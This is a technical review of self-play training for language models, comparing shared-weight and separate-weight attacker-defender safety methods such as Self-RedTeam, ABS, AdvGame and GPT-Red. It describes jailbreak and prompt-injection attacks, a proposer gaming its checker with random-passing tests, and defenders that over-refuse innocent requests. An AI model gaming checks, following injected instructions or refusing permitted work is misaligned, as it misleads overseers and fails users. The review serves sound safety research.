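*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model and trains them separately. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the Solver earns a reward for matching it. No external program checks the answers. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match the label, and it is reduced for questions worded like others in the same batch. The Solver trains only on questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.

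R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on mathematics tests from 42.6 to about 49, while Absolute Zero reached 46.4 on the same model. R-Zero trains directly on mathematics and Absolute Zero trains on code, so the difference in scores doesn't show that separate weights are better.

A more direct test comes from a version of R-Zero in which one model plays both roles:

| Round | Two copies: mathematics score | Two copies: correct labels | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct labels |
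|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The single model peaked after one round and then declined, while the two copies improved for three rounds. This is unusually direct evidence that sharing weights can do harm. But the single model still scored above its starting point after four rounds, and the two copies eventually declined too.

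Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident when it answers its own questions. If it writes a question based on a mistaken belief, the same belief may lead most of its answers to agree on the wrong label. Alternatively, training as the Challenger may have weakened the model's problem-solving before it voted on the labels, or the single model may have written harder questions. The label accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Two copies also have twice as many trainable weights as one.

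The result may not apply to systems with an external checker. In Absolute Zero, Python supplies the correct answer, so an overconfident solver gets no credit for a wrong one. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues compare their single model with two separately trained copies.

Wei and colleagues also trained their model in each role alone. Training it only to write bugs made its repairs worse, and training it only to repair a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play helped less than full self-play. The repair-only model had neither practice at writing bugs nor a supply of new ones, so the comparison doesn't establish that skill at writing bugs transferred to repairing them.

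### What an external checker prevents

An external checker prevents training on wrong labels if it tests the right thing. Wrong labels are one cause of R-Zero's decline, but perhaps not the main one. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while a model with 4 billion weights kept improving until only 48.8% were correct. They suggest that training on self-generated data may also reduce variety or amplify a model's existing biases.

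Checkers can also reject malformed problems, but they don't ensure that valid ones are worth solving. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. These bugs passed the checks, but the solver learned little from them. Asking the model to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

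A proposer could also exploit the checker. Wei and colleagues describe a hypothetical test that passes at random, with the probability that maximizes the proposer's reward. Requiring the test to always give the same result for the same code wouldn't solve the problem, because the result could depend on a scrambled version of that code. Different repairs would then pass or fail unpredictably, and the solver would learn nothing.

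A simpler strategy for the proposer is to keep adjusting one kind of problem. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves. Every problem is valid and has the ideal difficulty, but the solver practises only one skill. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing problems on varied real data and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

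Loss of variety can be hard to detect. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in existing safeguards. The safeguards compare problems only within the current batch, so old types can return in later rounds, and they compare wording, so problems that require the same reasoning can count as different if they are phrased differently. R-Zero's repetition penalty has both weaknesses, though removing it still lowered the mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer stops producing usefully new problems early in training, at about the time the solver's progress stalls, and that standard measures of word variety do not detect the change.

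### Why progress stalls

According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), proposer-solver systems collapse after a few rounds because their problems drift towards the trivial or unsolvable. This generalisation is too broad because it includes Absolute Zero. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with that system, the 7- and 14-billion-weight models were still improving after 200 steps on tasks like those in training, although the 3-billion-weight model levelled off.

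*Survive or Collapse* (2026) concludes that stability depends more on which problems enter training than on how the system rewards answers. A strict filter on problems kept training stable under every reward tested, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, and no reward prevented collapse without the filter. When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, giving the proposer access to correct answers made training collapse faster, because clean problems made it easier for the solver to settle on answers that were consistent but wrong.

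Stable training can still stop producing improvement. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) study mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They argue that over long runs, the problem-writer learns to earn rewards with artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. To prevent this, they have the language model also judge whether a proposed problem would help with the target problems. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-weight model trained this way solved more problems than a 671-billion-weight model given four attempts at each.

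*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) offers a more general explanation. Once the solver has learned what it can from the available problems, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs. Its weights keep changing, but it gains no new information. This could happen with one network or two, so giving the proposer and solver separate weights would not be enough to prevent it.

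## One language model as attacker and defender

In Self-RedTeam, one language model writes jailbreaks and responds to them. The method depends on a classifier to label answers as harmful or harmless, because no program can check for harm as directly as Python can check whether a program gives the right output.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues start with 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts. Half are harmful, like the request to delete government files, and half are innocent but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.

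Half of the harmful prompts and half of the innocent ones go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest. It disguises the harmful prompts and makes the innocent ones look suspicious without making them harmful. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.

The classifier, WildGuard, then gives three verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful request or answering an innocent one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both. If both amounts are 1, the main outcomes are:

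| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Innocent | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Innocent | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Each role also gains or loses $r_{\text{format}}$ depending on whether it separates its reasoning from its answer correctly. The attacker gains $r_{\text{revision}}$ if the classifier gives the rewritten request the same label as the original, and loses it otherwise.

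Suppose these amounts are also 1, the format is correct and the rewrite keeps the original intent. If the defender refuses the request to delete government files, it receives 2 + 1 = 3 and the attacker receives −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. If it writes the program, it receives −1 and the attacker receives 4. For the innocent request, a helpful answer again gives the defender 3 and the attacker 0, while a refusal gives the defender 1 and the attacker 2. The two rewards add up to 3 in all four cases, so even with the bonuses, one role can gain only if the other loses.

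The innocent requests discourage blanket refusal only if they stay innocent. The attacker gets a reward for keeping the original label because it could otherwise change the mix of requests to its own advantage. It would make harmful requests innocent if the defender refused too much, and innocent requests harmful if the defender answered everything.

Training takes about 200 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the full method, the model also learns from 30,000 ordinary examples with answers it wrote before self-play began. These examples are meant to preserve its conversational ability.

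### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt (Theorem 1). In that version, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt $y_0$ gets an unsafe response. The attacker could send $y_0$ every time and hold the defender to −1. Because an equilibrium attacker has nothing to gain by switching, the defender's score must already be that low. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this was not an equilibrium:

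$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \le -1 < 0 \le V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^{\text{refuse}})$$

Here $V$ is the defender's average score, and the stars mark the equilibrium policies.

"Safe" in this theorem means safe according to the judge. The proof also assumes that the defender has one fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses, and the proof then guarantees only that the average score for each prompt is not negative, so a prompt that normally gets a useful answer could still occasionally get a harmful one. The proof treats the attacker and defender as policies that can change separately, so it does not justify sharing weights between them.

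A defender can be safe without being useful. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues show that a defender that refuses everything and an ideal defender can both be in equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no safe response scores above 0. The refusing defender and the ideal defender, which would answer innocent prompts helpfully, both score 0, and neither can improve. The attacker cannot gain by changing in either case. The two defenders behave differently only on innocent prompts, which the attacker never sends, so the game's scores don't favour the useful one.

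La Malfa and colleagues reach the always-refuse result by limiting the attacker to policies close to that of a reference attacker that already sends such prompts. They prove that a small change in the attacker can change the defender's score only slightly. This still allows a small gain from answering, so they also assume that no such gain exists.

Self-RedTeam's training does not meet these conditions. A quarter of the defender's prompts are innocent requests that the attacker doesn't rewrite. With the values in the table, a defender that refused everything would average 1.5 even if all the attacker's rewrites were harmful, while an ideal defender would average 2. Refusing everything is therefore not an equilibrium strategy in the game that Liu and colleagues trained on. La Malfa and colleagues are right that the theorem doesn't guarantee usefulness, but their result doesn't show that Self-RedTeam's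 training tends towards blanket refusal. A milder problem is that the classifier checks whether the defender answered an innocent request, but not whether the answer was any good.

In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat the extra requirements as constraints on both roles. The attacker must remain able to produce innocent prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They write that the theorem then applies "verbatim", but its proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, which the constraint on the defender forbids. The proof would need a different safe fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful requests.

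They also explain that training replaces these constraints with penalties, which must be large enough to approximate the constraints well. Penalties of 1 would be too small. Against a defender that answers everything, an attacker that turned an innocent request into a harmful one would receive a reward of 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, while a faithful attacker would receive 0.

Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, two of Self-RedTeam's designers, later co-wrote *Reflections and Fragments* with La Malfa and others. The paper proves a simpler version of the always-refuse result: if a game scores only malicious conversations, and refusing throughout is always safe, then refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy. It proposes instead to find the defenders that never fail on malicious conversations and choose the one that is most helpful in the worst innocent case.

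### Effects on safety and helpfulness

Liu and colleagues trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model with its tendency to refuse deliberately removed. They used 14 safety tests, 11 with fixed prompts and three in which an attack method adapts to the model. Some of the results, in percent before and after training, were:

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Suspicious-looking innocent prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
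|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

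AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to those of a strong reference model.

The paper's headline figure is a cut in attack success of up to 95%. This matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests in one test, where the success rate fell from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%. Across nine measures of harmful behaviour, the average relative improvement for the four ordinary models ranged from 33% to 45%. More than a third of WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded against the Qwen models.

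Adaptive attacks also became less effective. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, still succeeded against the trained Qwen models 62% to 80% of the time. Self-RedTeam's game has only one exchange per round, so the defender gets no practice against multi-turn attacks.

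WildGuard scored both the training games and some of the tests, so the models could have learned to get good scores from WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues checked this by training the 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. The resulting model did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures, including some that WildGuard scored. Separate judges scored the adaptive attacks.

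Over-refusal was modest in the ordinary models. They answered slightly fewer of the innocent prompts that resemble jailbreaks, but slightly more of those in XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming wording. Over-refusal was much greater in the Llama model that started without refusals, which went from answering nearly all of the jailbreak-like innocent prompts to about four in five. Private reasoning also affected over-refusal. The ordinary Llama model answered only 52.8% of the jailbreak-like prompts when it was trained without private reasoning and the extra conversation examples.

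The Qwen models' scores for knowledge and scientific reasoning barely changed, but they became worse at following precise formatting instructions. On IFEval, which tests this, the 14-billion-weight model fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. Training the models to reason in a fixed template seems a likelier main cause than self-play, because the same model scored 79.9% after self-play without private reasoning, and a model trained only as a defender, without self-play, fell just as far.

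### What the comparisons test

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training in just one role. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from a model trained only to attack a fixed defender. They also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each model into 35 known tactics. The attacker-only model used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play model used no tactic for more than 29.8% of its attacks.

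Much of that gap probably comes from the attacker-only model losing variety. Self-play increased diversity by only 4.1% compared with the untrained model. An attacker facing a fixed defender can keep repeating whatever works, but old attacks stop working against a defender that learns.

The defender-only model trained on a fixed set of requests. With the extra conversation examples included in both methods, attack success rates were:

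| Model | WildJailbreak: defender only | WildJailbreak: self-play | HarmBench: defender only | HarmBench: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Self-play did better for every model on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the training requests. On HarmBench the differences were smaller, and self-play did worse for two of the five models.

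Neither comparison includes a pair of separate models that learn from each other, so both test co-adaptation, not weight sharing. They are also imperfect tests of co-adaptation, because self-play produced 50% more training samples, and the description of the data implies that the defender-only model saw plain requests but no rewritten attacks. Some of the defender-only model's disadvantage may therefore come from not being trained on disguised requests, which a fixed list of jailbreaks could have supplied.

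An adapting opponent can also help when the attacker and defender have separate weights. In the GPT‑Red experiments, OpenAI found that defenders became more robust and improved faster when they trained against attackers that kept learning than when they trained against frozen ones.

Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly to save memory. Self-play needed no more memory than defender-only training, though it took 44–48% longer because the model had to write the attacks. They also argue that a single model can find and correct its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside attacker. That argument is untested, since a test would require a comparison with a two-model setup. It is also not obvious why a model would be good at finding weaknesses it doesn't know about.

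### An outside re-evaluation

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues ran their own tests of the three Qwen models trained with Self-RedTeam. They used many of the same benchmarks, and they too found that training reduced attack success, but by much less. The table gives the change after training in percentage points:

| Model | WildJailbreak attack success: Liu and colleagues | WildJailbreak attack success: La Malfa and colleagues | XSTest safe questions answered: Liu and colleagues | XSTest safe questions answered: La Malfa and colleagues |
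|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −32.7 | −6.4 | +1.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.5 | −17.1 | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −37.0 | −18.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 |

The two teams also got different scores for the untrained models, so their test settings must have differed. La Malfa and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam as a "blunt instrument" that sacrifices helpfulness for safety, and they blame colliding gradients. The evidence for this is thin because XSTest has 250 safe questions, so the declines they measured amount to four to seven extra refusals per model.

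Their tests of general ability are more worrying for small models. The 3-billion-weight model's average on five reasoning tests of 300 questions each fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, mostly because its score on commonsense questions fell from 69.9% to 50.3%. The largest model's average did not fall. La Malfa and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so a replication by a team with no method of its own would be valuable.

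### Other single-model designs

In Safety Self-Play, the shared-weight method from *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, a judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The rewards are

$$r^{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r^{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4}$$

They always add up to 1.

The main addition is a memory of failures. The system stores an attack's goal when the attack gets too low a reward, and stores the attack itself when the defence against it does. It later replays these cases, prioritising those with low rewards and those it has rarely replayed, and removes a case once the model handles it well. The memory is meant to prevent forgetting, like the saved opponents in OpenAI Five.

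On Qwen2.5-7B, Safety Self-Play reduced PAIR's success rate from 80.4% to 2.4%, or to 5.5% without the memory. It also produced attackers that succeeded 84.5% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 59% against GPT-4o. They were about as good as those from Jailbreak-R1, which trains only an attacker. These results would be surprising if sharing weights left both roles in the "stagnant middle ground" that La Malfa and colleagues predict.

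The always-refuse problem applies more directly to this method than to Self-RedTeam. All 5,000 of its training goals are harmful, and the defender gets the maximum reward for refusing, so nothing in the game discourages it from refusing everything. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports that the trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Four other defences refused between 29.6% and 36.2% of them. But the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal the training added. Training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79.5% to 72.6%.

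The paper includes one result in favour of sharing weights. In a version without the unified model, PAIR succeeded 6.9% of the time instead of 2.4%, and the other attacks also worked better. The strength of this evidence depends on what replaced the unified model. If the replacement attacker was fixed, for example, the change would also have removed co-adaptation.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third role, an evaluator that learns to distinguish unsafe answers, plain refusals and safe, useful guidance. The defender earns 1 for useful guidance, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe answer, so training encourages it to do more than refuse. Although the paper also describes its method as self-play, the three roles are separate models that start from the same base. Tan and colleagues leave open whether one model could learn all three roles, and they expect training it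 to attack would probably make it less safe as a defender.

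## Separate weights for attacker and defender

Researchers have given the attacker and defender separate adapters or separate complete models to keep the two roles from interfering with each other. Some of these systems beat Self-RedTeam on safety tests, but separate weights are not the only possible reason.

### One adapter per role

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues call their method Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). It keeps Self-RedTeam's prompts and judge, but training never changes the base model. Each weight matrix $W$ in the attention and feed-forward layers gets one small addition for the attacker and another for the defender:

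$$W_{\text{att}} = W + U_{\text{att}}V_{\text{att}}, \qquad W_{\text{def}} = W + U_{\text{def}}V_{\text{def}}$$

Each $U$ is tall and narrow, and each $V$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated a change the adapter can make. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in $W$.

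If $\phi_A$ and $\phi_D$ are the two adapters, each has its own objective:

$$J_A(\phi_A \mid \phi_D) = \mathbb{E}[-r(y_A, y_D)], \qquad J_D(\phi_D \mid \phi_A) = \mathbb{E}[r(y_A, y_D)]$$

The game is still zero-sum. When the algorithm computes one role's update, it holds the other role's adapter fixed, so the two updates never change the same weights.

La Malfa and colleagues trained ABS on the same three Qwen2.5 models as Self-RedTeam. In their main results, the adapters add 100 million weights to the 3-billion-weight model, 80 million to the 7-billion one and 250 million to the 14-billion. On three H200 GPUs, 100 training steps took just under two hours for the smallest model and about five hours for the largest.

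The comparison with Self-RedTeam depends on the size of the model. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Test | 3B: Self-RedTeam | 3B: ABS | 7B: Self-RedTeam | 7B: ABS | 14B: Self-RedTeam | 14B: ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
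| DAN | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

Two more tests count refusals of harmful requests. ABS refused more often than Self-RedTeam on StrongREJECT at every model size, but on XSTest's harmful prompts it did so only at 3 billion weights. Overall, ABS did clearly better with the smallest model, and results were mixed with the middle one. With the largest, ABS did worse on five of the seven tests.

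The shrinking advantage fits the idea that larger networks have more room to keep two roles apart, but it also fits the simpler explanation that changing every weight does more damage to small models. Self-RedTeam's 3-billion-weight model lost about seven points on the reasoning tests, while the ABS version lost less than one. At 14 billion weights, the ABS model and the base model have identical scores on all five reasoning tests, so either the adapter hardly affects ordinary answers or it was inactive during those tests.

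La Malfa and colleagues also say ABS over-refuses less, but the figure they give for it looks like a copying error. They report that the 7-billion-weight ABS model answered 91.5% of XSTest's safe questions, against 88.8% for Self-RedTeam. Their main results give ABS 88.4% on those questions, and 91.5% is its refusal rate on XSTest's harmful ones.

### Whether separation made the difference

La Malfa and colleagues report no run that uses one adapter for both roles. In their appendix, they vary only the adapter's rank and the number of training steps.

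When the smallest ABS model used a rank-16 adapter instead of a rank-32 one, 86.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it, only slightly fewer than the 88.5% that succeeded against Self-RedTeam. On DAN, 52.0% succeeded, compared with 60.3% for Self-RedTeam and 32.0% for the rank-32 adapter. The roles are equally separate at both ranks, so separation alone did not produce most of ABS's lead on these tests.

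La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker. They had each attacker disguise 100 harmful requests and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the answers gave substantive harmful help. They tested the attackers against the untrained base model and then against each other's defenders:

| Attacker | Defender | Attacks that succeeded, 3B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
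| Self-RedTeam | Base model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Base model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

With only 100 prompts, the 17-point gap between the two smaller attackers has a margin of error of about 12 points. ABS attackers were probably stronger, but how much stronger is uncertain.

The reason for their advantage is also uncertain. At 3 billion weights, ABS attacks averaged 233 tokens and Self-RedTeam attacks 59; at 7 billion, the averages were 251 and 90. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that length and varied wording seem to be the key factors. According to GPT-5.4's notes, the smaller Self-RedTeam attacker also often gave advice about improving the prompt instead of writing an attack. An adapter might avoid that failure because it preserves the base model's ability to follow instructions, whether or not the defender uses the same adapter.

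La Malfa and colleagues conclude from matches between the two methods that the shared-weight defender is "markedly more permissive". But each defender faced a different attacker, and the ABS attacker was already stronger against the base model. The defenders differ much less in how far they reduced each attacker's success from its base-model level than in the raw percentages. Self-RedTeam's defender cut the ABS attacker's success by about half at 3 billion weights and a quarter at 7 billion, while the ABS defender cut the weaker Self-RedTeam attacker's success by two thirds and one third.

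### Testing all four pairings

When a trained attacker rarely beats a trained defender, the defender may be strong or the attacker may be weak. *Reflections and Fragments* deals with this by testing trained and untrained versions of both roles in every combination. La Malfa and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with separate adapters and 1,040 harmful goals. As in PAIR, the attacker refined its approach after seeing each answer, but it did so within one three-turn conversation. Its success rates were:

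| | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

The trained defender cut the success of both attackers by more than half. The trained attacker also did better than the untrained one against both defenders. But as the defender improved, its refusals of innocent requests rose from 2.1% to 7.4%.

These figures come from the strongest checkpoint, with one run for each pairing. Half of the goals came from AdvBench, and most of those were also in the training data. The other half came from WildJailbreak and did not overlap with the training data. On the WildJailbreak goals, the defender still halved the success rate, but the attacker's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

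The defenders' resistance carried over unevenly to Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation and was not used in training. Its success rate fell from 73% to 61% against a Gemma model but hardly changed against Qwen (28% to 27%) or DeepSeek (6.5% to 5.8%).

Both roles improved with separate adapters, but La Malfa and colleagues trained no shared adapter for comparison, so one might have done as well.

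### Two complete models

*MAGIC* and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* go further and give each role a complete model. Wen and colleagues expect shared weights to cause gradient conflicts, so all versions of MAGIC keep the roles separate. Their tests on Llama-3.1-8B vary how the defender trains:

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench disguised attacks that succeed | Suspicious-looking innocent prompts answered |
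|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 21.3% | 99.2% |
| Defender trained without the game | 7.3% | 0.9% | 51.2% |
| Only the defender learns | 2.8% | 0.1% | 68.0% |
| Both learn | 4.1% | 0.3% | 84.0% |
| Both learn, after the attacker studies worked examples | 28.1% | 3.2% | 95.6% |

The defender was safest when only it was learning, but it then refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Letting the attacker learn too made the defender much more useful but slightly less safe. Preparing the attacker with worked examples reduced over-refusal further, but far more WildJailbreak attacks succeeded.

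The full MAGIC method gets results close to Self-RedTeam's on the same Llama model. Self-RedTeam let through fewer WildJailbreak attacks (21.4%) and answered slightly fewer innocent prompts (93.6%), while MAGIC did much better on HarmBench. The results are only roughly comparable because the untrained scores in the two papers differ slightly, and they don't clearly show that two models are better than one.

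Paulus and colleagues, who call their method AdvGame, object to sharing weights partly because it could teach the attacker to refuse to attack. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so they used it as the defender and a copy with its refusals removed as the attacker. With shared weights, both roles would have had to start from the same model.

They also replaced the zero-sum reward. For a harmful request, the defender should offer safe, related information, which they call deflection, while the attacker tries to make it comply. For an innocent request, the defender should comply, while the attacker tries to make it deflect. Gibberish counts as neither compliance nor deflection, so the attacker gains nothing by provoking it.

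In each round, the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender answers each one twice. A judge picks the better answer to each version. It then compares those two winning answers to decide which version was the better attack. A version that changes the meaning of the original request cannot beat one that preserves it. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ to prompt $x$, the defender minimises

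$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the defender favours the winning answer over the losing one more strongly than the reference model does. The attacker's loss has the same form, with attacks in place of answers. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons instead of numerical scores.

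AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their method to see which ones mattered. The figures are attack success rates:

| Version | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame with DPO | Separate | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
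| Numerical scores and GRPO instead of DPO | Separate | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | Separate | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | Separate | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | Separate | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues name two major differences, the separate models and the new reward, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing. It does suggest an upper limit on how much of full AdvGame's gain over Self-RedTeam came from separating the models. Moving from Self-RedTeam to the GRPO version brought only 2 of the 12 points gained on HarmBench and 5 of the 26 on DAN, but 19 of the 33 on WildJailbreak.

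The full AdvGame method generates its training texts with a moving average of each model's recent weights. The last row shows AdvGame with the latest weights used instead. This version did worse than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though its attacker and defender were separate models. For this method, averaging the weights over time mattered more than any benefit separation could have provided alone.

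AdvGame's defender also resisted PAIR much better than Self-RedTeam's, with 7.2% of attacks succeeding versus 37.2%. It had no advantage against GCG, which adds strings of unreadable characters (25.3% versus 23.4%). It answered somewhat fewer of WildJailbreak's innocent prompts (94.4% versus 98.4%).

### Several defenders for one attacker

GPT‑Red, OpenAI's separately trained attacker, mostly uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. It may change only one designated piece of this material, but it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task.

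OpenAI first studied the method in smaller experiments. The attacker started from a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the defender started from a smaller GPT-5 model. GPT‑Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training also included ordinary tasks to preserve its general abilities.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A varied group of defenders, each robust to different attacks, rewards the attacker for finding the weakness of the particular model it faces. OpenAI tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then replaying each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

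Saved copies of a single network, like those in OpenAI Five, would probably be too alike to provide this variety. Separate weights alone would not provide it either, since OpenAI's single-defender runs had separate weights and still lacked it.

OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a reconstruction of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT‑Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against the new model. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one difficult class, which imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1. It also resisted more than half of the attacks in each of several groups that OpenAI had kept out of training, with a high of 89%.

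GPT‑Red helped train GPT-5.6 and also provided most of these tests, so GPT-5.6 may have adapted specifically to GPT‑Red's style of attack. The human-written attacks from the contest are a more independent check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. However, the models differ in many ways besides their exposure to GPT‑Red, and OpenAI does not compare GPT‑Red with an attacker that shares the defender's weights. GPT‑Red also had less training on jailbreaks, the subject of Self-RedTeam's game.

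### Memory, balance and stability

Training a second 7-billion-weight model with a standard optimiser takes about 112 gigabytes more memory, or roughly 16 bytes per weight. Paulus and colleagues used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours per run, eight to generate text and eight to train.

Using a separate adapter for each role avoids nearly all of this extra memory use. The training run for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Reflections and Fragments* needed 150 to 165 gigabytes, mostly for two copies of the frozen model, one for generating text and one for computing updates. The two adapters and their optimiser together added about half a gigabyte. If the main reason for sharing weights is to save memory, one adapter per role is therefore an alternative that uses little more.

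Keeping separate weights requires no extra compute or memory after training, because developers deploy only the defender. They can also reuse the attacker. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded 55.6% of the time against a Qwen model that had not yet had adversarial training, compared with 45.0% for PAIR and 61.6% for GCG.

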